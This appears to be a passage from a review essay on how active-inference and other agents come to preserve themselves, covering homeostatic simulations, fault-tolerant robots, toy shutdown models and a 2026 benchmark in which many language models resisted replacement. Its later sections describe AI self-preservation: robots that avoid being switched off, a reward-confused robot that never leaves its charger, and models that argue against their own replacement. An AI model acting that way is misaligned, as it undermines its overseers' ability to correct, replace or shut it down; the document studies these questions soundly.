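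Han and colleagues think SMiRL was less successful because it penalizes all surprising changes alike, including a move from danger to safety. They got better results by penalizing states where the agent's expected performance depended heavily on which action it chose. Combined with training that greatly amplified bad experiences, this penalty produced hesitation in about 32% of runs.

Their result is only weak evidence against surprise minimization. The agent had a written goal, and the added term measured errors in predicting the next state instead of how rare a state had been during the episode. The term would therefore not penalize a danger that the agent fully expected, which was Klein's point about predictable hunger. The printed formula for the term also has the opposite sign from SMiRL's, so it rewards unlikely states, although the text says it penalizes them. If the program followed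 the formula, the experiment tested an agent that sought surprise.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes changing the environment instead of the reward. In the planned experiment, resources are limited, so an agent cannot sustain the stable habits that would otherwise trap it. A dark room would eventually run out of food. This would give a SMiRL agent a reason to leave only if starving produced unusual observations and death did not end the episode.

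## Simulated active-inference agents that can die

SMiRL agents had no hunger or thirst, and whether they avoided death depended on what the program did after they died. Other researchers have given active-inference agents a simulated body that runs down and a programmed preference about its state, and the simulation ends if the body fails. These experiments mostly test how well an agent can keep its body healthy when it has been programmed to prefer that.

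Much of the theory comes from Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*. An animal that expects healthy blood glucose cannot easily control it directly, because a meal raises it only minutes or hours later. They suggest that the animal learns a model linking immediate actions, such as putting a burger in its mouth, to the later rise in its blood glucose. It can then act on the more immediate prediction and eat before its glucose gets dangerously low.

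In 2022, Tschantz, Barca and colleagues simulated several forms of this control, which *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) summarizes. One agent corrected changes in its body after they happened. Another moved its set point in advance when it inferred from its surroundings that a change was coming. The most elaborate agent planned its actions by comparing its anticipated body temperature with a preferred value, which the researchers set to zero. Changing the precision of the agents' bodily signals stopped them from adjusting properly.

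### A stress hormone that moves the target

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes an agent that can die. Its body has two variables, Energy and Socialness, which range from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.03 at every step. The agent's stomach rumbles when Energy is below a set point, initially 0.7, and it feels "lonely" when Socialness is below its own set point. The agent dies if Energy reaches 0, but not if Socialness does.

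At each step, the agent can eat, play or explore. Eating restores 0.4 of Energy, but only if food is present, and there is a 20% chance of that at any step. Playing does the same for Socialness if a friend is present. Exploring restores nothing but guarantees that both food and a friend will be present at the next step. The Energy from a meal lasts about 13 steps, so the agent has to eat successfully at least that often in the long run.

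Khan and Lowe then added a simulated version of the stress hormone cortisol. It rises when the agent's observations become more surprising and when the agent has no clear favourite among its possible actions:

cortisol = previous cortisol + change in surprise + (1 − gap between the best and worst actions)

The hormone adjusts the set point for Energy, and in one version of the agent it also slows learning. Khan and Lowe ran each of four versions ten times, for up to 300 steps.

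| Version | Share of the run alive | Choices: eat / play / explore |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, fixed set point | 41% | 13 / 87 / 0% |
| Learning, fixed set point | 68% | 32 / 33 / 35% |
| No learning, hormone adjusts the set point | 89% | 15 / 85 / 0% |
| Learning, hormone adjusts the set point and the learning rate | 96% | 35 / 32 / 33% |

The hormone more than doubled the survival time of the agent that did not learn. That agent chose to eat only slightly more often, but it seems to have eaten at better times. Its set point rose from 0.7 to an average of 0.81, so its stomach began to rumble about four steps earlier, which gave it more time to come across food.

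A designer could get the same margin by setting the target at 0.81 from the start. Khan and Lowe did not test an agent like that, so their results show the value of a higher target more clearly than the value of a hormone that tracks surprise. Their printed formula also contradicts their description of stress as raising the set point. It divides the old set point by 1 plus the change in cortisol, so a rise of 0.1 in cortisol would lower a set point of 0.7 to 0.64.

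The longest-lived version also had the most cortisol. In a real animal, prolonged stress causes damage, which this simulation leaves out. Khan and Lowe therefore prefer the version that had less cortisol and survived for 89% of the run.

### Sharpening the most urgent signal

An animal that monitors its thirst closely has less capacity to monitor its hunger. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (August 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues tested whether an agent lives longer if it concentrates its attention on its most urgent need.

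Their world, AffectWorld, is a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent's food and water levels start full and drop by one each step, and the agent dies if either reaches zero. Its air level drops while it stands in water, but running out of air is not fatal. The agent also receives a dummy signal that never changes. It survives a trial if it lasts 60 steps. Each agent went through 100 trials on a layout and kept what it had learned about its senses from one trial to the next.

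The agent reads each of its four needs through a noisy signal. Precision here is the probability that a reading is correct, and the researchers fixed the total across the signals at 2.60. A uniform agent gives each signal 0.65. The attentive agent gives 0.90 to the need it believes is most urgent and about 0.57 to each of the others. A control agent uses the same two values but gives the higher one to its least urgent need.

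Across 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived 41% of trials and the uniform agent 20%. The control did worse than the uniform agent, with a confidence interval of 11% to 18%, so uneven attention does not help unless it goes to the right need. A planner given the true model of the environment survived about 66% of trials, which the researchers treat as a ceiling.

The obvious explanation is that the attentive agent knows its own body better. It did learn to read hunger more accurately from the same number of observations. But precision also affects how the agent scores its plans. Suppose a plan will leave hunger at level s. With precision κ, the agent predicts that it will read s with probability κ and each of the five other levels with probability (1 − κ)/5. If c(s) is the logarithm of the preferred probability of reading s, the plan's expected score for hunger is:

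expected score = [κ − (1 − κ)/5] × c(s) + a constant

The constant is the same for every plan. The multiplier in brackets is 0.58 for the uniform agent. For the attentive agent, it is 0.88 for the urgent need and 0.48 for the others. So attending to hunger changes what this agent pursues as well as sharpening a signal, because its planner gives the hunger preference about 1.5 times as much weight as the uniform agent's planner does, and its other bodily preferences about 17% less.

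The researchers' tests fit this reading. When they withheld the altered precision from the planner but left it in perception, survival fell by 20 percentage points, about half the benefit. When they altered precision only in the planner, on the easy layouts, survival was 87%, compared with 70% for the full agent, though the smaller sample makes this difference unreliable. They switched off the planner's reward for gaining information about its state in these experiments, so curiosity does not explain the result.

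Shifting attention helps mainly when the most urgent need changes. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, an agent that always attended to hunger survived as often as one that chose what to attend to at each step. When the more urgent need alternated between food and water, the flexible agent did better by 23.5 points.

These results depended on a fairly stable world. In another test, food could turn to poison as the agent stepped onto it. As the chance of this rose from 2% to 10%, the attentive agent's survival fell from 56% to 8%, and its lead over the uniform agent shrank from 34 percentage points to 4.

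### Food beyond the end of the plan

The AffectWorld agents plan three steps ahead. Whether that is enough depends on where the food is. If the food is too far away for the plan to reach, a stronger preference for it does not help.

Suppose an agent has five steps until hunger kills it and food is four steps away in a straight line. Its preferences favour a full stomach:

| Hunger level | Preferred probability | Surprise under preferences (nats) |
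|---|---|---|
| 5 (full) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 0 (dead) | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Over the next three steps, the agent's level will be 4, then 3, then 2, whether it walks towards the food, walks away or stands still. Every plan has a total surprise of 6.09 nats, so the preference for a full stomach doesn't favour any of them. Making the agent ten times as hungry, by multiplying every surprise by ten, still gives every plan the same score, 60.9.

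The agent has no reason to prefer any direction, so it chooses at random among four moves and staying put. It has a one-in-five chance of stepping towards the food, which is the only choice that brings the food within reach of a three-step plan. After any other choice, the agent has four steps left and the food is at least four steps away, so at best it arrives just as its level reaches zero.

Looking four steps ahead solves the problem only if the agent also reliably follows the best plan. The plan that reaches the food now has a total of 6.78 nats and every other plan has 9.30, so an agent that always takes the best plan will eat. But the AffectWorld agents choose plans at random, favoring those with better scores. There are 625 four-step plans, and if only one reaches the food, an advantage of 2.53 nats raises its chance of being chosen from 0.2% to only about 2%.

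*Supervised structure learning* (2023) reports how planning depth affected success on puzzles in which an agent rearranges objects to match a target. On puzzles that needed four moves, agents that looked two moves ahead succeeded about 40% of the time. Looking four moves ahead raised this to about 85%, and five moves to 100%.

Distance had a similar effect in the August study. The uniform agent never survived when the farther resource was three or four squares from the start, and no agent survived when it was six squares away. Planning may not be the only reason for the failures at six squares, since the agent's model of hunger runs from 0 to 5. If the body has the same levels, the agent would die on the way even with a perfect plan.

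One layout that the researchers left out of their main comparison gives more direct but limited evidence. In this layout, the uniform agent died when it planned three steps ahead with the true model but survived when it planned four. When it had to learn the model, it died even when planning four steps ahead. The four-step tests used one random seed and ten trials. Food and water were both within two squares of the start, so the agent did not die simply because they were out of reach.

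Planning further ahead can also help an agent conserve food. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues, 2024) simulates an agent whose food supply shrinks when it eats and grows back when it doesn't. The agent strongly prefers to be full and has no preference about how much food is left. A one-step plan would account for the benefit of eating but not the shortage that follows, so the researchers had the agent plan three steps ahead. They report that it learned to hold back from eating even when it was not completely full.

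A designer can remove the need for long plans by giving the agent preferences for places on the way to food, much as Torresan and colleagues did for tiles on the way to a goal. The agent then has a reason to take the first step, but the designer must already know the route.

### Changing the preferences instead

In the August study, precision changed the weight of the agent's preferences indirectly. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, compared this with changing the preferences directly. In that study, an agent that believes it is thirsty can either pay closer attention to its thirst or assign a higher preference to water.

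In a more dangerous version of AffectWorld, the agent can suffocate. Drinking puts it underwater, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it recovers only one per step on land. The agent can therefore die by drinking for too long as well as by drinking too little. This version has one food tile and one water tile, and neither runs out. Episodes last up to 120 steps.

The agent that changed its preferences recalculated them at every step. The less food it believed it had in its body, the more strongly it preferred food, and likewise for water. If it believed it was within about one level of dying of thirst, food and empty tiles received a score of −500, so it preferred water to almost anything else. If it believed it was close to starving, water received the same penalty. Oxygen had no such rule, because no tile in this world supplies air.

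| Agent | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Uniform precision, fixed preferences | 56% |
| More precision for the most urgent need | 83% |
| Changing preferences for food and water | 67% |
| Both | 94% |

The gain from changing preferences alone was uncertain, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. The interval for precision ran from a gain of 12 points to a gain of 44. The researchers averaged these results over only 11 layouts, which they had originally selected for a different task.

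Changing preferences also kept the agents' most endangered need further from its lethal limit than the other method did. Because these agents spent less time close to death, they learned less about what their signals looked like near it. Their model of their own bodies was worse overall but slightly better for the conditions they experienced.

Assigning more precision to a signal helped even when the signal itself did not improve. In one variant, the body's readings stayed equally noisy, but the agent treated the most urgent one as more reliable when it updated its beliefs and planned. Survival rose by 33 points on six of the layouts. This suggests that changing how the agent uses a signal can matter more than improving the signal. However, this planner also rewarded information, so the formula from the August study does not cover everything that changed.

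Looking back at their results, the researchers noticed that changing preferences had raised survival by 36 points on the five layouts where the baseline struggled and lowered it by 11 on the other six. Perhaps focusing more on one need helped struggling agents but distracted those already coping. To test this, they sorted 72 new layouts into hard, middle and easy groups based only on how the baseline agent performed. They fixed the analysis in advance, and their main prediction was that changing preferences would help on the 24 hard layouts.

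It did not, with an estimated effect of −0.8 percentage points (interval −2.5 to +1.6). The benefit was largest on the easy layouts, at 19 points, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Averaged over all 72 layouts, however, both methods improved survival, and using them together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers had also planned these secondary analyses.

The length of the agents' plans may explain the failed prediction. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent survived for about 8.3% of an episode, or 10 steps. Hunger and thirst have ten levels and drop by one each step, so an agent that starts full dies after 10 steps if it never eats or never drinks. The researchers broke the ties between these layouts by ranking those with more travel as harder. So in many of the hard layouts, a three-step plan probably could not reach something the agent needed.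 A stronger preference for distant water would then have no effect, as in the example with food four steps away.

### The price of dying

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) avoids the short horizon by working backwards from every possible state instead of listing plans. Its agent plans roughly 100 steps ahead. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, loses one unit of energy per step and gains 15 from a meal, up to a maximum of 30. Food comes and goes, and the agent has to stand on a source to find out whether it has any. If its energy reaches zero, it can never move again.

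The designers made this agent indifferent between all living states and gave zero energy a preferred probability of one in a million, so each step spent dead carries a penalty of 13.8 nats. Death is permanent, but the agent weights each later step 1% less than the one before, so the total penalty is about 1,382 nats.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not use that figure in their main experiments. They tried three prices for dying:

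- At 1,382, agents lived a long time but became rigid and stayed in a small part of the grid.
- At 100, they both survived and explored. The researchers chose this price, although it corresponds to a preferred probability of 0.37 for being dead instead of one in a million.
- At 0, many agents rated a nearly dead body as better than a full one.

Of the results in these studies, the last comes closest to removing an active-inference agent's preference for survival. Such an agent is penalized for unclear observations whenever it is away from food, and a death that carries no penalty of its own stops this. SMiRL agents had the same incentive to die when every further step could only lower their total reward. The effect disappeared in agents that stuck closely to their best plan, probably because they spent their time on a food source, where they could see clearly.

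An agent multiplies its plans' scores by a number, d, before choosing among them, and a higher d makes it more likely to choose the best plan. In the earlier example, only one of the 625 four-step plans reached the food, and the agent had a 2% chance of choosing it. Multiplying the scores by 3.5 would raise that chance to about 92%. In the experiments with a price of 100, agents with a d of 0.5 wandered over most of the grid and lived an average of 539 steps. Agents with a d of 10 lived 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of their time on a single food source.

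These longest-lived agents had found something close to the dark but nutrient-rich place that Clark described. They picked one predictable spot and stayed there, but unlike the agent in the original dark-room objection, they did not starve. Their preferences did not favour that spot over any other living state. It offered food and clear observations, and they had no reason to leave.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the active-inference agents with an agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions and has no preferences about its body. This agent also stayed alive, as expected from the earlier argument about entropy maximizers. When their lifespans were similar, the variety-seeking agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps and the active-inference agent made 3.8. So an agent can protect its life without preferring any bodily state, if its designer rewards something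 the agent loses by dying.

### An agent that expects to survive

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, who created AffectWorld, describe a more ambitious version of its agent in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (September 2026). The agent has three needs and is built around a "guiding hypothesis" that it will survive. It works out which need is most pressing, given its body and the opportunities around it, and chooses actions that increase its confidence in the hypothesis. The researchers want to know whether such an agent could have feelings.

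Solms and colleagues discuss a test from animal research in which zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine. Because these drugs have no nutritional value, many scientists take this as evidence that the fish experience pleasure. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly if a signal that used to accompany relief of a need no longer did. It would return to the place with the signal, believing that its condition was improving. As its real need grew, its bodily signals would eventually outweigh the misleading one.

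They predict this but report no experiment that tests it. The prediction is plausible because the agent, like the earlier one that silenced its stomach with a pill, learns about its body only through signals. Solms and colleagues also point out that a system with a faulty sensor could pass the same test without any feelings, so they think researchers should examine the mechanism and not rely on behaviour.

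The guiding hypothesis also can't be an ordinary one, because the agent, like the animal in a famine, has to keep looking for food even when it has good evidence that it will die. Solms and colleagues accept that the agent's preferences for certain bodily states are pre-programmed, and argue that evolution programmed ours.

### What the designers wrote in

Each of these agents relies on several things that its designers supplied.

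| Agent | Preferences | What counts as death | Other parts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Lowe | No stomach rumble and, less strongly, no loneliness | Energy reaches 0 | A starting model, the first set point and the hormone's formulas |
| Grimbly and colleagues, August | Every need near full | Hunger or thirst reaches 0 | How the body changes, and the rule for directing attention |
| Grimbly and colleagues, October | Scores for food and water, with a −500 penalty in emergencies | Any of three needs crosses its limit | How the body changes, a map of the resources, and the rules for shifting precision and preferences |
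| Mylonas and Moreno-Bote | All living states equal, zero energy very improbable | Energy reaches 0 | How food comes and goes, and the price of dying |
| Solms and colleagues | A set of bodily states to maintain | Failure to meet three needs | The rule for choosing the most pressing need |

The agents still infer the state of their bodies from noisy signals, choose where to go and, in most of the studies, learn part of their model for themselves. Comparisons between them are useful to anyone who wants to build a machine that looks after itself. But the designers built in the preference for a healthy body, so the studies compare only ways of pursuing it.

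The preferences and the conditions for death are also separate parts of the program. An agent that ran out of air survived in August but died in October, because the researchers had changed the simulator's rules. The August agent avoids an empty stomach because "empty" is far from the preferred level, and would do so just as much if an empty stomach were harmless. The same agent would eat until it died if the simulator were changed to make a completely full stomach fatal.

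The August agent would not learn to stop overeating, either. It has up to 100 trials on a layout, but it learns only what its observations reveal about its body and the grid. Its preferences and its model of how its body changes stay fixed, so it could die of overeating in every trial and still prefer to be full at the start of the next.

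## Robots and language models whose objectives do not mention survival

Researchers made the agents in the last section mortal in order to study agents that can die, but engineers build most machines for other purposes. A factory arm's objective, for example, is to move boxes. The arm may run for ten years, which makes "on" one of its characteristic states, but it stays on because technicians power it, repair it and replace its worn parts.

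### An arm with a frozen sensor

Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) simulated a two-joint robot arm in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, other sensors measure its speed, and a camera tracks the hand. The controller combines these readings into a belief about the arm's pose, weighting each reading according to its precision, and moves the arm until the believed pose matches a target. Eight seconds into the run, the first joint's encoder froze and kept reporting the same angle.

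The arm then settled in the wrong pose. A simplified example with one joint shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder has frozen at 10 degrees, the camera still works, the controller weights both equally, and the target is 30 degrees. When the joint reaches 30, the controller's estimate is 20, the average of 10 and 30, so the controller keeps moving the joint. It stops when the joint reaches 50, 20 degrees past the target, because its estimate is then the average of 10 and 50, which matches the target of 30.

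In the simulation, the two joints ended up 9.6 and 6.7 degrees from where they should have been. Baioumy and colleagues explain that the arm reached this pose by minimizing free energy, given one frozen sensor and one working one.

The remedy starts by comparing each reading with the one the controller predicted. A mismatch too large to be noise counts as a fault. Two more estimates, one from the joint sensors alone and one from the camera alone, show which source is faulty, and the controller sets that sensor's precision to zero. This took 60 milliseconds, and the final errors fell below 0.2 degrees.

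Older active-inference controllers were prone to false alarms about sensor faults. They included the target in the belief about the robot arm's state, so they predicted movement towards the goal. If someone changed the goal or the arm got stuck, the predicted and actual readings diverged even though every sensor was working. Baioumy and colleagues solved this by moving the target into a separate part of the model that selects actions. The false alarms were a practical example of the problem Yon and colleagues saw in using one prediction as both a belief and a desire.

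After this change, the controller estimates its state much as a standard tracking filter does and acts as a PID controller, like cruise control. According to the survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), the advantage of using free energy is that the prediction errors already in it can reveal a fault, so engineers need no extra monitoring signals or backup controllers.

In a follow-up, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, let the controller learn how far to trust each sensor. If a sensor has precision ω and prediction error ε, its share of the free energy is:

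½(ωε² − ln ω)

This is lowest when ω = 1/ε², so if a sensor's errors double in size, its precision falls to a quarter. The table gives their results for the joint with the frozen encoder, converted to degrees.

| Method | Typical error in the belief about the joint |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.4° |
| Learn precision all the time | 0.42° |
| Learn precision only after detecting a fault | 0.45° |
| Set precision to zero after detecting a fault | 0.14° |

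Learning was less accurate than cutting the sensor off, but it needed no thresholds worked out in advance.

The learning rule also carries a risk because it reduces the weight of any sensor whose readings keep conflicting with the controller's beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong. If a thermometer correctly shows that a motor is overheating while everything else suggests that it is cool, the controller could learn to ignore the thermometer.

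The free energy these controllers minimize includes errors in position, speed and control but not wear or heat, so such an arm would keep reaching for its target while its motor burned out. The experiments tested only simulated sensor faults, not damage to the arm itself.

### What happens when the battery runs low

In the engineering account by de Vries, a low battery limits how much a robot can compute. A drone tracking several targets has to divide its processing among them, and each share shrinks as the battery drains. De Vries proposes splitting the calculation into many small local updates that the robot can interrupt at any moment. With less power, the robot makes fewer updates, so its beliefs become cruder, but it can still act on them.

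De Vries illustrates this with a team of robot footballers that prefer good scoring positions, winning the ball back and covering in defence. Nothing in the example gives a robot a reason to leave the pitch and recharge, so its play would get worse as its power fell, until the robot stopped.

De Vries says that when observations are missing, the robot's beliefs drift back towards its prior. This is sensible when the ball is hidden behind another player. But if the battery gauge fails, a robot with a simple prior will drift towards believing that its charge is at its usual level, unless its model also includes how fast the battery drains.

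In *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020), Pezzato, Hernández Corbato and colleagues account for a low battery. They combine active inference with a behaviour tree, a branching program of checks and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly in a fixed order. The tree sets the robot's preferences, and active inference chooses the actions.

In one test, a robot in a simulated shop had to put an item on a table but found a box in the way. It could push the box only with an empty gripper. The program therefore gave "gripper empty" a temporary preference of 2, which outweighed the preference of 1 for holding the item. The robot put the item on its own tray, pushed the box aside, picked the item up again and placed it on the table.

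In a design example that they did not test, the tree first checks whether the battery's charge is above a critical level. If it is not, a safety routine overrides active inference. They could have used active inference here too, with a strong preference for being charged.

*EcoNet* (2025) applies a similar design to a household battery. The agent prefers low energy costs and compares 729 plans at each step. It charges the battery when electricity is cheap and discharges it when electricity is expensive. A fixed rule protects the battery by preventing the agent from discharging it at or below 20% or charging it at or above 80%.

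A rule has an advantage here because other preferences cannot outweigh it. The agent that risked destruction to look behind a door preferred not to be destroyed, but its curiosity outweighed that preference. But a rule covers only the dangers its author thought of.

An agent might also learn to look after its body without any written preference. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025), a simulated agent learns which bodily sensations are usual for it and treats them as preferred. When a sticker on its left arm causes an unusual sensation, the agent reaches for the sticker with its right hand. This is the closest any of these systems comes to maintaining itself without being told to. But like other agents that learn their preferences, it maintains whatever it is used to, so it should have no reason to reach for a sticker it had worn throughout training.

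An agent also could not learn in this way how to treat being off, because it has no sensations while it is off and so never records that state. A designer has to decide how to count it, as the SMiRL researchers had to decide what followed death.

### An agent that prefers to be off

Suppose the designer lists "on" and "off" as two possible outcomes, and the agent can bring about either one with certainty. If its preferences give "on" a probability of 0.9, staying on has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and going off has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

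| Preferred probability of "on" | Cost of staying on | Cost of going off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | Stay on |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | Go off |

The algorithm is the same in every row. An agent with the last set of preferences would correctly minimize expected free energy by looking for its own switch.

A defender of the free energy principle could reply that agents that try to switch themselves off don't last, so we rarely meet them. That is a fair point about organisms, but a machine could try to switch itself off every day and still last for decades if its owner turned it back on each morning.

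Curiosity changes the result slightly. Suppose an agent that stays on will learn which of two equally likely rooms is behind a door, and it has no preference about what it sees or whether it sees anything. The expected information gain is 0.69 nats, so the agent stays on as long as its preferred probability of "on" is above one third. An agent with a mild preference for being off would therefore stay on while it had something to learn, and then switch itself off.

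### Survival as a means

An agent can resist being switched off even if it has no preference about being on. For example, a delivery robot might be indifferent between "on" and "off" but give "parcel delivered" a preferred probability of 0.9. If it stays on, it will succeed 95% of the time, and its average surprisal relative to its preferences will be 0.22 nats. If it is switched off and nobody else delivers the parcel, the surprisal will be 2.30 nats.

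The instrumental account of self-preservation, associated with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to protect themselves whatever their goals are. The free-energy account is constitutive. It holds that an agent's staying in its characteristic states is part of what makes it the agent it is, and needs no further goal.

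The two accounts make different predictions when a replacement is available. The table compares the indifferent robot with one that also gives "on" a preferred probability of 0.9.

| What happens to the parcel if the robot is off | Indifferent robot: on / off | Robot that prefers "on": on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delivers it | 0.22 / 2.30 | 0.32 / 4.61 |
| An equally good robot takes over | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 2.52 |
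| A better robot takes over (99% success) | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 2.43 |

The robot that is indifferent to being on or off steps aside for a better one, but the robot that prefers to be on never does. Both minimize expected free energy, so we can't infer from this alone whether an agent prefers to stay on.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, turns this distinction into a formal condition. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is operating. If U is the agent's utility and G is how well it achieves its final goal, the agent is indifferent to its own existence when:

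U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

So the agent values its continued operation exactly as much as that operation contributes to its goal. The indifferent delivery robot meets this condition in every row. The other robot violates it by 2.20 nats, which is the extra value it places on being switched on.

Mao argues that superintelligent AI can be aligned only if it meets this condition. But the condition allows more resistance to shutdown than its name suggests. If nobody else will deliver the parcel, the indifferent robot has a 2.09-nat reason to keep itself running. Mao accepts that an indifferent agent may act on an accurate judgment that it is the best one for the job.

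Adding a small preference for survival to a robot's objective can go wrong, even though the robot needs to survive anyway. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how, using an example with three abstract states that we can illustrate with the delivery robot. An order arrives about once every 100 steps. The robot must then spend a step on its charger, for a reward of −1, before making a delivery, for a reward of 100. If it does this every time, its average reward is about 0.97 per step.

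If the designer counts a step on the charger as worth 5, one twentieth of a delivery, then making deliveries earns about 1.03 per step by this measure and staying on the charger earns 5. The robot therefore plugs itself in and never leaves, losing 1 at every step by the original measure. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect in their example if the final goal is valuable enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

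Pezzato and colleagues' shop robot avoided this problem because its program deleted the temporary preference for an empty gripper once it had served its purpose. Otherwise, the robot would have kept a preference against holding anything.

The confusion can also arise without a designer's mistake. People often choose things for what they lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices will treat such means as ends. An AI system that learns from people who value survival for other reasons could therefore come to value it for its own sake.

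### Kapelko's mapping

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to derive the instrumental goals from active inference. The paper defines an agent as a system that sustains itself through a balance between curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of control an agent has over its future, measured as the most information its actions can carry about the states that follow:

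empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

For example, an agent that can move to any of four places has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If it is switched off, its actions make no difference and its empowerment is zero.

Kapelko then matches each of six instrumental goals to one or both of these drives, for example resource acquisition to empowerment and self-preservation to both. The match for self-preservation is plausible because an agent that is switched off can't learn or control anything. The variety-seeking agent in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's experiments stayed alive for a similar reason.

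Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds". Kapelko appeals to "empirical evidence" in the abstract, but the support for the mapping between goals and drives is a table that pairs them by description. The paper also says agency arises in a system that minimizes a weighted sum of curiosity (the error in the agent's predictions) and empowerment. With positive weights, minimizing this sum would drive the agent towards predictable situations in which its actions have no effect, such as a dark room with a locked door. Making the weights negative would fix this, but the agent would then be maximizing prediction error.

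Even a repaired version would give the constitutive account little support. The standard expected free energy has no empowerment term, so a designer would have to add one. And an agent that stays on to keep its options open is treating survival as a means to an end, which is already part of the instrumental account.

### Language models as active-inference agents

A language model learns by predicting text. A training algorithm adjusts the model to lower the surprise of each next word or word fragment, so it appears to be a large-scale surprise minimizer.

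In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov concluded that language models fit the active-inference picture, except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. They therefore called the models "atypical" active-inference agents. They expected the loop to close, and thought this could give the models a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

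Language models now work as agents that run a program, read the result and decide what to do next, so they have much of the loop between action and perception. But active inference also requires the agent to choose its actions because they lead to probable or informative observations. Developers usually train these agents further by rewarding completed tasks or answers that people like. An agent trained in this way can observe the effects of its actions without trying to make those effects predictable.

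If a language model did try to minimize the surprise of its future input, it might not protect itself. Its dark room would be a conversation that endlessly repeats the same phrase, because such a conversation is very easy to predict.

Solms and colleagues write that language models "lack existential stakes", because inventing a false answer has no consequence for the model's survival. Their own agent has simulated bodily needs and moves closer to its end whenever it misjudges them.

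This is compatible with *Predictive Minds*, since a system could predict and act without needs. The contrast is also less deep than it sounds, because the bodily agent has something at stake only through a rule its designers wrote to end its run, and a developer could write a similar rule that deletes a language model when its scores drop. As in the switch-off example, the model would act to avoid deletion only if its training had given it a reason to.

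Human writing could give a language model a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose that in 80% of the stories a model reads, a computer that learns it is about to be shut down objects. To minimize surprise, the model should give "it objects" a probability of 0.8, regardless of how objecting would affect its own continued operation. If someone then tells the model that it is a computer facing shutdown and lets it continue the text, it will usually object. If 80% of the computers in those stories had accepted shutdown instead, the model would usually accept it too.

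So surprise minimization can produce self-preserving behaviour in a language model, but through imitation of human text. Mao thinks this imitation is the most likely source of the self-preservation seen in current models, though the paper does not test the idea.

### A test with two roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) measures self-preservation by having models decide whether an organization should replace one AI system with another. The models are not asked whether they want to survive, because training can teach a model to deny that it does. In each of the 1,000 generated scenarios, the new system scores higher on standard tests, by about two percentage points on average. Each model judges every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement.

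Migliarini and colleagues asked models to recommend keeping or replacing an old system, once while playing the old system and once while playing the new one. A consistent model should give the same recommendation in both roles. Their self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, but replacing it when it played the new one.

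The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, but they would produce the opposite pattern just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that the opposite pattern was extremely rare.

When biased models played the old system, they cited switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. When the researchers asked the models to judge as outsiders, they often kept the old system if the difference in scores was small, so some of the reluctance to switch was ordinary caution. Overall, though, the outsiders' choices were closer to those the models made as the new system, which suggests that the bias came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the old one.

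The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model:

| What the added sentence said | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing added) | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
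| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so only the last change in its column is clearly larger than the noise. For the standard version, direct instructions made a large difference but did not remove the bias.

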